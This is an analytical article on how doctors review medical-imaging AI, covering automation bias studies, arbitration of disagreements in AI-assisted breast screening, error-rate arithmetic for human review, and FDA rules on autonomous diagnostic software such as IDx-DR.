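Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. The researchers gave them suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system, but had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

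| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Experience reduced it, but even very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the suggested one was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. They rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own BI-RADS skills at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

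The drop is measured against cases with correct AI suggestions, not cases with no suggestion, so it includes the help those correct suggestions gave radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, cautions that the AI was simulated and wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Radiologists might learn to distrust software that is wrong 30% of the time, but they might also check less carefully if errors were rare.

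Wrong advice from people can do similar damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of its label.

### Wasting a good prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found nearly the opposite problem. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without AI predictions. The AI gave a probability for each abnormality instead of a category. They used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

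The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their error by 4%. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. In simplified form:

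$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{AI evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

The AI evidence is how many times more often the AI gives this result to patients with the abnormality than to patients without it. A radiologist who combined everything correctly would have $b = d = 1$. The estimates were $b = 0.26$ for the AI evidence and $d = 0.88$ for the radiologists' own reading, so they gave the AI far less weight.

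Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI result is eight times as common in patients who have the abnormality as in patients who don't. If the AI evidence is entirely new, the odds should rise to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would say 34%.

The radiologists also treated the AI prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If the AI's prediction was based on a faint shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account, it adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 20%, but the radiologist still raises it to 34%. That figure is too low if the AI evidence is new and too high if it isn't, so telling radiologists to trust AI more, or less, wouldn't fix the problem.

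The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. If a doctor always shifts their assessment partway towards the AI's, the shift is too small when the AI is right and too large when it is wrong. The form of the advice may also matter, because Dratsch and colleagues gave doctors a category to accept or reject, whereas a doctor given a probability can settle on a value between it and their own estimate.

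*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that people give AI too little weight. Doctors vary widely around the average, though. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which uses the same data, found that radiologists with a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

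### Newer evidence, including from pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied automation bias in pathology, and knew of no earlier systematic work on it in that field. They asked 28 pathology experts, over half with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this percentage to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a DNA test, and the researchers used a cutoff of 25%. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with AI.

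With the AI's help, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds per image. But in 67 of the 560 AI-assisted readings, the experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% cutoff. They were right to switch in 29 of these and wrong in 38. The AI may not have caused all 38 wrong switches, because experts who repeated the task without AI would also have changed some answers, and the experiment had no such group. The ten-second limit didn't make wrong switches more common, but the resulting estimates were further off, by 28 points on average instead of 19.

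An AI result can also reinforce a doctor's mistake. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), this happened when an AI estimate matched a pathologist's own error. *What's the Difference?* (2026), which summarizes the result, reports that time pressure weakened the effect.

The AI in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) was much more accurate. It was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those. But in 81 of the 93, they had already been wrong without AI, so the AI introduced at most 12 of these errors. In another 477 readings, pathologists who had been wrong without AI were right with it.

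A study without such a baseline can easily overstate automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation with residents, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. All 93 lung readings would count as automation bias under that rule.

Inexperienced doctors remain the most vulnerable to AI errors. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reaches this conclusion about young pathologists. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers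 called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The numbers are small, but experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment.

Evidence from routine work is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, and agreement rates alone can't distinguish between the two. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, although many other things affect mortality.

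A population-scale study of computer-aided detection, older software that marked suspicious spots, gives a reason for caution. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarizes the study and reports that accuracy was lower with the software (0.871) than without it (0.919), on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

### When review lowers the error rate

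Catching AI errors is only part of the job, because a reviewer can also change a correct result to a wrong one. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and $o$ the share of its correct results that the doctor wrongly changes. The error rate after review is:

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)o$$

This is lower than $e$ only if $ec > (1-e)o$.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the doctor corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly changes 3% of its correct results. Among 1,000 patients, the AI makes 50 errors, and the doctor corrects 20. But the doctor also wrongly changes an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct results. The error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%, even though the doctor overrides the AI for only a small minority of patients.

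Other values give these error rates after review, with the AI still wrong in 5% of cases:

| Share of AI errors corrected | 1% of correct results wrongly changed | 3% wrongly changed | 5% wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.95% | 6.85% | 8.75% |
| 40% | 3.95% | 5.85% | 7.75% |
| 80% | 1.95% | 3.85% | 5.75% |

A small change in $o$ matters so much because nearly all the AI's results are already correct. Even a doctor who caught every error would raise the error rate by wrongly changing more than about 5.3% of the correct results. With a weaker AI that is wrong 20% of the time, a doctor with $c$ = 40% and $o$ = 3% can be very useful, reducing the error rate to 14.4%. Review therefore becomes harder to justify as AI improves, unless doctors also become more selective about when they override it.

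The mammography and lung studies allow a rough calculation with real doctors:

| Reviewers | AI error rate | AI errors corrected | Correct results wrongly changed | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, inexperienced | 30% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38.3% |
| Mammography, moderately experienced | 30% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 35.7% |
| Mammography, very experienced | 30% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28.7% |
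| Lung pathology | 2.3% | at most 22.5% | about 7% | 8.7% |

Only the very experienced radiologists were more accurate than the AI's suggestions, and only slightly. The others would have scored better by copying every suggestion, even though 30% were wrong. Some of these errors were probably harmless, though, since neighbouring mammography categories can lead to the same care.

The lung result is more striking, because pathologists who had seen the AI's results still made nearly four times as many errors as the AI. The true gap is smaller if the reference standard shares some of the AI's mistakes. The pathologists were more accurate with AI than without it, but they were a poor check on the AI in these cases.

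Review can succeed, though, as it did in the prostate grading experiment by Bulten and colleagues. The rules of review also affect the result. For example, the two-point rule for AIM-NASH lowers both $o$ and $c$ in the formula.

The formula counts all errors equally, but doctors and patients consider some worse than others. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from the radiologists' decisions that they considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed abnormality. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose the 20 corrected errors were all missed cancers and the 28.5 new ones were all false alarms. Counted at half weight, the new errors would equal about 14 missed cancers, so review would be worthwhile despite the higher error rate. If the new errors were instead cancers that the AI had found and the doctor wrongly dismissed, the formula would understate the harm of review.

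The AI's threshold for flagging a case also matters. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were better at overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from AI than when it came from a human, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Yet final accuracy was lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), because the AI flagged more healthy women and the second readers didn't correct enough of these extra false alarms.

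### Reading before seeing the AI result

One remedy is to have doctors record their own grade before they see the AI's. They then have to examine the image themselves, and the hospital can later see whether they changed their minds. (The order may also influence jurors, but that concerns liability, not accuracy.)

There is only weak evidence that doctors are more accurate when they form an opinion before seeing the AI result. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI before reading them again with it. The estimates of $b$ and $d$ include these radiologists, so forming an opinion first doesn't seem to eliminate the underweighting or the double counting. It also doesn't protect a doctor when the AI happens to make the same mistake, as in the experiment on tumour percentages.

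*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents to grade mammograms, look at the AI result and then reconsider. They sometimes changed a category because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI. Some residents may therefore have felt surer without looking at the image again.

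These experiments were not designed to compare the two orders, so they can't show how much the order matters. The German breast screening study offers some evidence from practice. Its "safety net" alerts came after the radiologist's own reading and led to the finding of 204 cancers, which is a good argument for a second look. But the study didn't test whether showing the alerts from the start would have found fewer cancers. The worklist also showed the AI's normal tags, so even the first reading wasn't entirely free of the AI's influence.

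### Confidence scores, warnings and heat maps

Dratsch recommends showing doctors how confident the AI is, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends the same. The chest X-ray experiment gave every prediction as a probability, and its results are discouraging. Radiologists should have relied on their own reading when the probability was middling, but those predictions made them less accurate. When the AI put the chance of an abnormality between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas correct use of the evidence would have lowered them.

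The same radiologists saw performance figures and 50 example cases before they started, but this general information about the AI's accuracy wasn't enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings can reduce the influence of a biased AI. Its participants classified invented tissue samples for invented diseases, so the result may not apply to a pathologist with years of training and a full worklist.

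All this evidence comes from experiments, not routine care. Martin's finding suggests showing doctors their own track record as well as the AI's. A radiologist who knows that she misses one nodule in five has a better reason to look again when the AI flags one. But Martin found only an association, so a trial would have to test whether giving doctors this information helps.

Heat maps and outlines can direct a doctor to something overlooked, as they did for some of the residents, but they are less reliable for judging whether the AI is right. The false marks in the aneurysm experiment pointed to real features of the blood vessels, which may be why inexperienced readers found them convincing. In Rosbach and colleagues' tumour-percentage experiment, the screen outlined the cells that the AI had detected and showed example images to explain its prediction, yet the experts still made 38 wrong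 switches. Every AI-assisted reading included these explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether there would have been more or fewer wrong switches without them. The breast screening studies used outlines in practice, but together with scores or alerts, so they don't isolate the effect of the outlines.

### Test cases and selective review

A hospital could measure how often its doctors catch AI errors by mixing test cases with deliberately wrong AI results into their ordinary work and removing those cases before any report reaches a patient. The 12 false suggestions in the mammography experiment were test cases of this kind, and they show that such a measurement is possible. If the doctors catch 40% of errors, about 90 wrong results would be enough to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points, which is a lot for one doctor but feasible for a department. To find out whether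 review helps, the hospital would also have to count how often its doctors change correct results. The mammography experiment measured automation bias, not whether regular test cases make doctors more careful, so the case for them as a remedy is still mostly theoretical.

Another option is to give doctors only the cases on which the AI is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this for one chest abnormality, using the performance they had measured. The best policy gave most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Even when they assumed a missed abnormality was extremely harmful, radiologists read only about 51% of the X-rays, mostly without seeing the AI prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the policy that made the fewest harmful errors also saved about $4.90 of radiologist time per patient. The simulation assumes that radiologists would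 read a worklist full of difficult cases as carefully as an ordinary one, and the researchers acknowledge that such a system could change what radiologists expect to find.

The Córdoba breast screening trial is closer to a test in practice, but its radiologists had AI support when they read the examinations that AI hadn't cleared. If the AI results had been hidden from them, an approach the chest X-ray simulation would support, they might well have missed some of the 54 extra cancers they found. The two studies used different software for different diseases, so a hospital that wants to review only uncertain cases would have to test separately whether its own doctors read those cases better with or without AI.

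## Who should settle a disagreement between a doctor and an AI reader?

When an AI second reader disagrees with the human first reader about a mammogram, a human arbitrator or panel usually settles the case. Two studies published together in Nature Cancer in March 2026 show how much this step matters. Both belong to AIMS (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening), a publicly funded research programme that tested Google's software on NHS mammograms. Many of the researchers work for Google.

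### What the AI reader found on its own

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran AI software on past mammograms from 125,000 women at five screening services. They compared the AI alone with the first human reader alone for the 115,973 women in the final analysis. Per 1,000 women, the first reader flagged 7.54 who had cancer and the AI flagged 9.33. The AI also flagged more women overall, 6.5% against 5.5%.

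Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening round, so neither figure is the rate at which the screening programme found cancer. The AI's 9.33 includes about 1,080 cancers, of which the programme had missed about 280 at the time. Where the researchers could check these later cancers, the AI had marked the right spot in little more than half, so a recall would not necessarily have found the others. ICT Health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* (2026) wrongly credits the 9.33 to AI working alongside a radiologist.

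Kelly and colleagues simulated that pairing and reported that it found 17.7% more cancers than two human readers. But the simulation stops before arbitration, so in effect it counts a cancer as found if either reader flagged it.

The researchers also ran the software on 9,266 current cases at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the recall threshold using images from 2016, and by late 2023 it was too low. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the reason. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, which brought the AI down to 6.7% and 10%, with human readers at 4.7% in both places. They had wanted the AI to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader, so the second service still missed the target.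 A badly set threshold mostly creates work for arbitrators, because they have to settle the disagreement each time only the AI flags a woman.

### What was left after arbitration

The second study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), included 45,602 of 50,000 women from two London centres. The researchers paired the original first reader's opinion with either the original second reader's or the AI's. Then 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, and the other arbitrates every recall.

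AI as second reader was non-inferior. Sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two humans, and specificity was 96.8% against 96.5%, with a margin of 5 points for both. Sensitivity looks low because this study also counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months. The number of cancers still flagged at each stage, worked out from the percentages in the study, shows what arbitration did:

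| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the pair of one human and one AI reader had flagged 70 more cancers than the pair of two humans. After arbitration, the difference was only 9, which could easily be due to chance.

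Arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged. The original screening had found 13 of them. The other 80 appeared later, 28 as interval cancers and 52 at the next screening round.

Some of these women were "correctly flagged" only in the sense that they had cancer, though. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of those, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to reject the mark. In the other 48, it had located at least one cancer correctly, and in 24 of those it marked nothing else. These 48 are a more realistic measure of how many women better arbitration could have helped. Even then, waiting may have done little harm in some of the cases found at the next round.

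The saving in work is more certain. Human readings fell by 46%, allowing for the 8.7% of women whose images the software couldn't process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading. But their own counts give only about 33% and 34% under that assumption, close to the 32% in the first study.

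### One dismissed cancer

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a mammogram at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. The first reader calls it normal, but the AI draws a box around a faint distortion in her left breast, so the case goes to two arbitrators.

They look at the new images, then at those from three years ago, in which the area looks much the same. They see the first reader's opinion and the AI's box only after that. The box has no score, so they can't tell whether the AI barely flagged her or flagged her with near certainty. They know that the software doesn't use earlier mammograms. They agree not to recall her, and three years later screening finds a cancer where the box was.

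Two human readers would both have called her normal, and she would have received the same letter. The AI reader picked up the cancer three years early, but this led only to an extra arbitration and didn't change her care. The AI could raise a disagreement but had no authority to settle it.

The arbitrators' decision was still reasonable. They overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women as well as the 93 with cancer, so they were right about 96% of the time. However, a 4% chance of cancer is above the 2% at which BI-RADS recommends a biopsy. The comparison is rough, since the 4% covers more than three years and some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, but it suggests that dismissing these women is less clearly safe than the 96% figure makes it seem.

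### Is it distrust of AI?

Arbitrators often dismiss faint findings, whether a human or an AI reports them. When both readers were human, arbitrators dismissed about 59% of the flagged cancers that appeared later, compared with 75% when one reader was an AI. Distrust of the AI and its misplaced boxes may each explain part of that gap. About three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all those who went to arbitration with AI, so many arbitrators probably also dismissed findings because they looked unchanged over time.

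In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI system read mammograms from nearly 55,000 women, and radiologists discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6% of those flagged only by AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. Yet cancer was much more common among the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged, with 19 cancers in 86 recalls, compared with 9 in 263 for those flagged by one radiologist alone, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

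Karin Dembrower's team suspects that radiologists rely less on AI than on a colleague, but acknowledges that the AI's findings may simply have been harder to see. If the panel recalled patients for only the most convincing AI flags, one would expect a high share of those patients to have cancer, whether or not the panel distrusted the AI.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German study, suggests the same. By its figures, the AI sent 861 extra women to the consensus conference, which recalled about 149 of them (17%) and found 10 cancers. That is about 12 cancers per 1,000 women flagged only by AI, against 10 per 1,000 in Sweden, where the panel recalled a far smaller share. The Swedish panel may therefore not have lost many cancers that a recall would have found at the time, though the comparison is only suggestive because the software and the women differed.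 Neither count includes cancers that the panels dismissed and that were found later, and AIMS found the loss among those.

### Comparing the rules

The AIMS counts also allow a comparison with rules that the researchers didn't test. For example, if either result were enough to trigger a recall, the outcome would be the figure before arbitration.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
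| Two humans read, humans arbitrate (now) | 48.0% | 96.5% | |
| Human and AI read, humans arbitrate | 49.2% | 96.8% | 46% fewer readings, more arbitrations |
| Human and AI read, either can recall | 65.4% | 88.2% | 46% fewer readings, no arbitration, about three times as many recalls |
| Two humans read, AI arbitrates | unmeasured, at most 55.7% | unmeasured, at least 91.3% | all first and second readings remain, no human arbitration |
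| Human and AI read, disputed cases get further tests | unmeasured, at most 65.4% | depends on the test | fewer readings, more imaging |

Among the 45,602 women, letting either reader recall a woman would flag 117 more cancers than having a human arbitrate between the same two readers. It would also recall about 3,900 more healthy women, or 33 for each extra cancer flagged. The ratio for cancers actually found would be higher, because a recall can't be relied on to find a cancer that the AI marked in the wrong place. The rule also moves work from the reading room to the assessment clinic, where radiologists do the ultrasound scans and biopsies, so a service that adopted AI because it was short of radiologists would gain little.

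AI arbitration between two humans is the rule with the least evidence. Humans arbitrated every case in the second AIMS study, although Imperial College London described it as looking at "the use of AI in arbitration" and ICT Health reported that AI had matched human arbitrators. An AI arbitrator, like a human one, would review only flagged cases, so it would never see the woman in the example. Two humans had flagged 403 of the 723 cancers, so even a perfect arbitrator could catch at most 55.7% of them.

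A real AI arbitrator would do worse. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared AI with first readers on 249,402 Danish screenings. When set to match the first readers' specificity, the AI caught 117 interval cancers to their 39, but only 1,156 of the cancers found at screening to their 1,252. The second comparison favours humans, since screening finds only the cancers that humans flag. An AI arbitrator would have little chance to catch the extra interval cancers, because humans flag so few of them. It would also save less time. At the AIMS centre that arbitrates only disagreements, human arbitration takes up about 9% of reading time, on the same five-to-one assumption.

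Further tests are the most promising alternative, if limited to the strongest AI flags. Warren and colleagues suggest extra imaging, an earlier follow-up, or sending cases straight to recall when the AI is very confident. For the woman in the example, another mammogram after one year would have been a reasonable compromise between a recall now and a three-year wait. None of these studies tested this. The nearest evidence is the German "safety net", which was limited to the most suspicious examinations. According to counts from Eisemann and colleagues, the accepted alerts led to 541 recalls, and 38% of the recalled women had cancer. Radiologists had already rejected about half the alerts, and a second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Still, 38% is far above the 20% among women recalled after arbitration with AI in AIMS.

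Human arbitration is therefore the best default, but the threshold for sending cases to it matters just as much. GEMINI, a British study of AI as an extra reader, sent 1,345 women to additional human arbitration, which resulted in 55 recalls and the detection of 11 cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that a stricter threshold would have sent 896 women to arbitration, with the AI still flagging 10 of the 11. Adjusting the threshold can't remove all the extra work, however. In a Norwegian simulation, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, the AI flagged exactly as many women as an average radiologist, but the share going to consensus still rose from 8.8% to 10.4% because the AI and the radiologist flagged different women.

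### Should arbitrators know which result came from AI?

The available evidence favours telling arbitrators which opinion came from AI, even though hiding the source might reduce distrust. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a Strasbourg experiment that randomly varied whether second readers knew that the first opinion came from AI. They corrected an AI error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, seven when they knew the source and six when they didn't, so disclosure doesn't seem to have made them reject correct flags more often. However, 13 dismissals are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the experiment had only four second readers, who reviewed every case instead of arbitrating disagreements.

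Telling arbitrators which boxes came from AI also lets them account for its weaknesses, such as ignoring earlier mammograms or, as over half of the AIMS arbitrators complained, flagging too many calcifications. Even when the source is hidden, arbitrators can often tell from the boxes.

Telling arbitrators which opinion is the AI's isn't enough, since the AIMS arbitrators knew this and still dismissed the 93 cancers. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box and telling readers what later happened to the women they had judged. This feedback would be slow, since many outcomes become known only at the next screening round, but it would let arbitrators learn which kinds of AI flag they are wrong to dismiss.

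## What do regulators allow AI to decide without a doctor?

The AIMS researchers chose to have humans settle every dispute. A hospital that wanted to leave humans out altogether would need three separate permissions. The manufacturer must be allowed to sell the software for that purpose, the rules on medical practice must allow the hospital to issue a result that no qualified person has checked, and a public screening programme or an insurer must agree to use or pay for the service.

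Different bodies grant these permissions, so a product can easily have one and lack the others. ChestLink, for example, had its European certificate, but the hospital in Leiden still had doctors check its results. Payment can also depend on permission to sell. American doctors bill with standard procedure codes. In a letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2026) explained that the American Medical Association grants a full code only if every device the procedure needs has any FDA clearance the law requires.

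### American device types and the doctor's role

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most radiology AI is in Class II, the middle one, and reaches the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If there is no similar product and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can request a De Novo classification, which creates a new device type that later products can use for comparison. (The qualification of AIM-NASH is different again, since it covers a method for drug trials and not the care of patients.)

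Four device types cover the radiology software that matters here. The federal regulations, which eCFR publishes online, define each type partly by what it leaves to people:

| Type | What the software does | What the regulation says about its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to urgent images | It doesn't mark a location or remove cases from the reading queue |
| Detection | Marks areas that may be abnormal | It doesn't replace a radiologist's review, do triage or recommend a diagnosis |
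| Diagnosis | Describes how suspicious a lesion is | The clinical user makes the diagnostic and treatment decisions |
| Detection and diagnosis | Finds and describes abnormalities | It doesn't replace a clinician's complete review |

FDA's *Product Classification* entry for triage software adds that it passes on nothing from its analysis beyond the alert itself.

Under these definitions, radiologists are still supposed to read every case as normal, so a hospital that let them skip scans below a certain triage score would be using the software for something its device type excludes. But the FDA mainly regulates what manufacturers sell and claim, and has much less control over what doctors do with a product afterwards. Insurers, the courts and the rules on medical practice would be stronger obstacles to such a policy.

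The required tests are also designed for software used with a doctor present. Companies selling detection or diagnosis software must show that doctors perform better with it, and companies selling triage software must show that it works as triage, for example by getting urgent images read sooner. Companies must also test the software alone, but they don't have to show what happens to patients if the doctor is absent. Software that cleared mammograms by itself would fit none of the four types, so its manufacturer would probably need a De Novo classification or the stricter Class III approval.

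The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. The FDA relaxed its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, but this doesn't extend the exemption to image analysis, because guidance can't override an Act of Congress.

### IDx-DR decides whether to refer a patient

The FDA has allowed AI to interpret images without a doctor in one area, diabetic eye disease. In April 2018, it granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which decides whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy. Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye and send them to the company's server. No eye specialist looks at the photographs. The software returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or images too poor to analyse.

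*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took better and wider images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded these to set the reference standard. The graders also had scans that show swelling in the retina, so the reference standard was based on more information than the software had.

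| Result | Reading centre: more than mild disease | Reading centre: mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software: detected | 173 | 65 |
| Software: not detected | 25 | 556 |

Adjusted for how the trial recruited patients, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes IDx-DR, and his colleagues write that the system exceeded the trial's goals of 85% and 82.5%. But the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the goal. They also calculated that sensitivity would be 80.7% in the worst case, if the software was wrong about every patient without a usable reference grade.

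About one in 23 people with a negative result had the disease, but the trial deliberately recruited extra patients with high blood sugar, which made disease more common. Among the 500 recruited in the ordinary way, 97 had more than mild disease. At that rate, about one in 30 negative results would be wrong. The software detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with proliferative disease.

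Abràmoff and colleagues compare the software's sensitivity with results from earlier studies, in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Specialists miss disease too, but the comparison doesn't show that the software is better at detecting it, because those doctors examined different patients and no ophthalmologist examined the eyes in the trial.

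In accepting the risk of errors from IDx-DR, the FDA considered their consequences as well as the device's accuracy. According to the agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should have every year anyway. A missed case usually progresses slowly, so the next screening may catch it. The agency also expects some missed patients to see an eye specialist for their annual examination.

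That last reason is weaker than it sounds, because IDx-DR mostly adds a test where there was none. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, and IDx-DR is meant for the rest. If the software misses a case in a patient who skips eye appointments, no appointment will catch it, and the result might even reassure the patient enough to skip the next one. But without the software, that patient would probably not have been examined at all.

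Autonomous triage in breast screening, by contrast, removes a reading that women already get. A false alarm there may lead to a biopsy, and a missed cancer may grow for years before the next mammogram. IDx-DR is therefore a good precedent for letting AI interpret an image alone, but it gives little reason to assume that the same accuracy would be acceptable in a mammography programme.

The FDA also limited what IDx-DR can decide. It authorized the software only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one camera model. Software changes that could significantly affect safety need a new submission. When the images are too poor to analyse, clinic staff must repeat the test or refer the patient. This rule matters because 10 of the 33 people in the trial with no usable result had more than mild disease, and a clinic that treated a missing result as negative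 would have missed them.

The labelling warns that the software doesn't look for other eye diseases. In the trial, it didn't flag 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with changes that can accompany macular degeneration. An ophthalmologist might have noticed these signs while checking for diabetic retinopathy. Physicians are supposed to review each IDx-DR result and advise the patient about referral, so the software is autonomous only in interpreting the photographs.

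Other companies have followed. EyeArt received clearance in 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of a third system, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. The paper was written largely by people at the company that makes the system.

### The Harrison.ai petition

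Harrison.ai, which sells AI for chest X-rays and brain scans, asked the FDA in October 2025 to drop the 510(k) requirement for many new radiology products. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025) announced the petition that December. The petition covered all four device types in the table above. Under its terms, a company with one clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have released more products of those types without FDA review, and a company with a triage clearance could have released more triage products the same way.

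The petition did not ask for AI to work alone. According to the American College of Radiology, its proposed conditions included a plan for monitoring each product after release and a rule that manufacturers supply only sites with suitable training. The main users would also have to be able to interpret the images without the software. Safety would thus have depended more on the doctor as the regulator gave up part of its own role.

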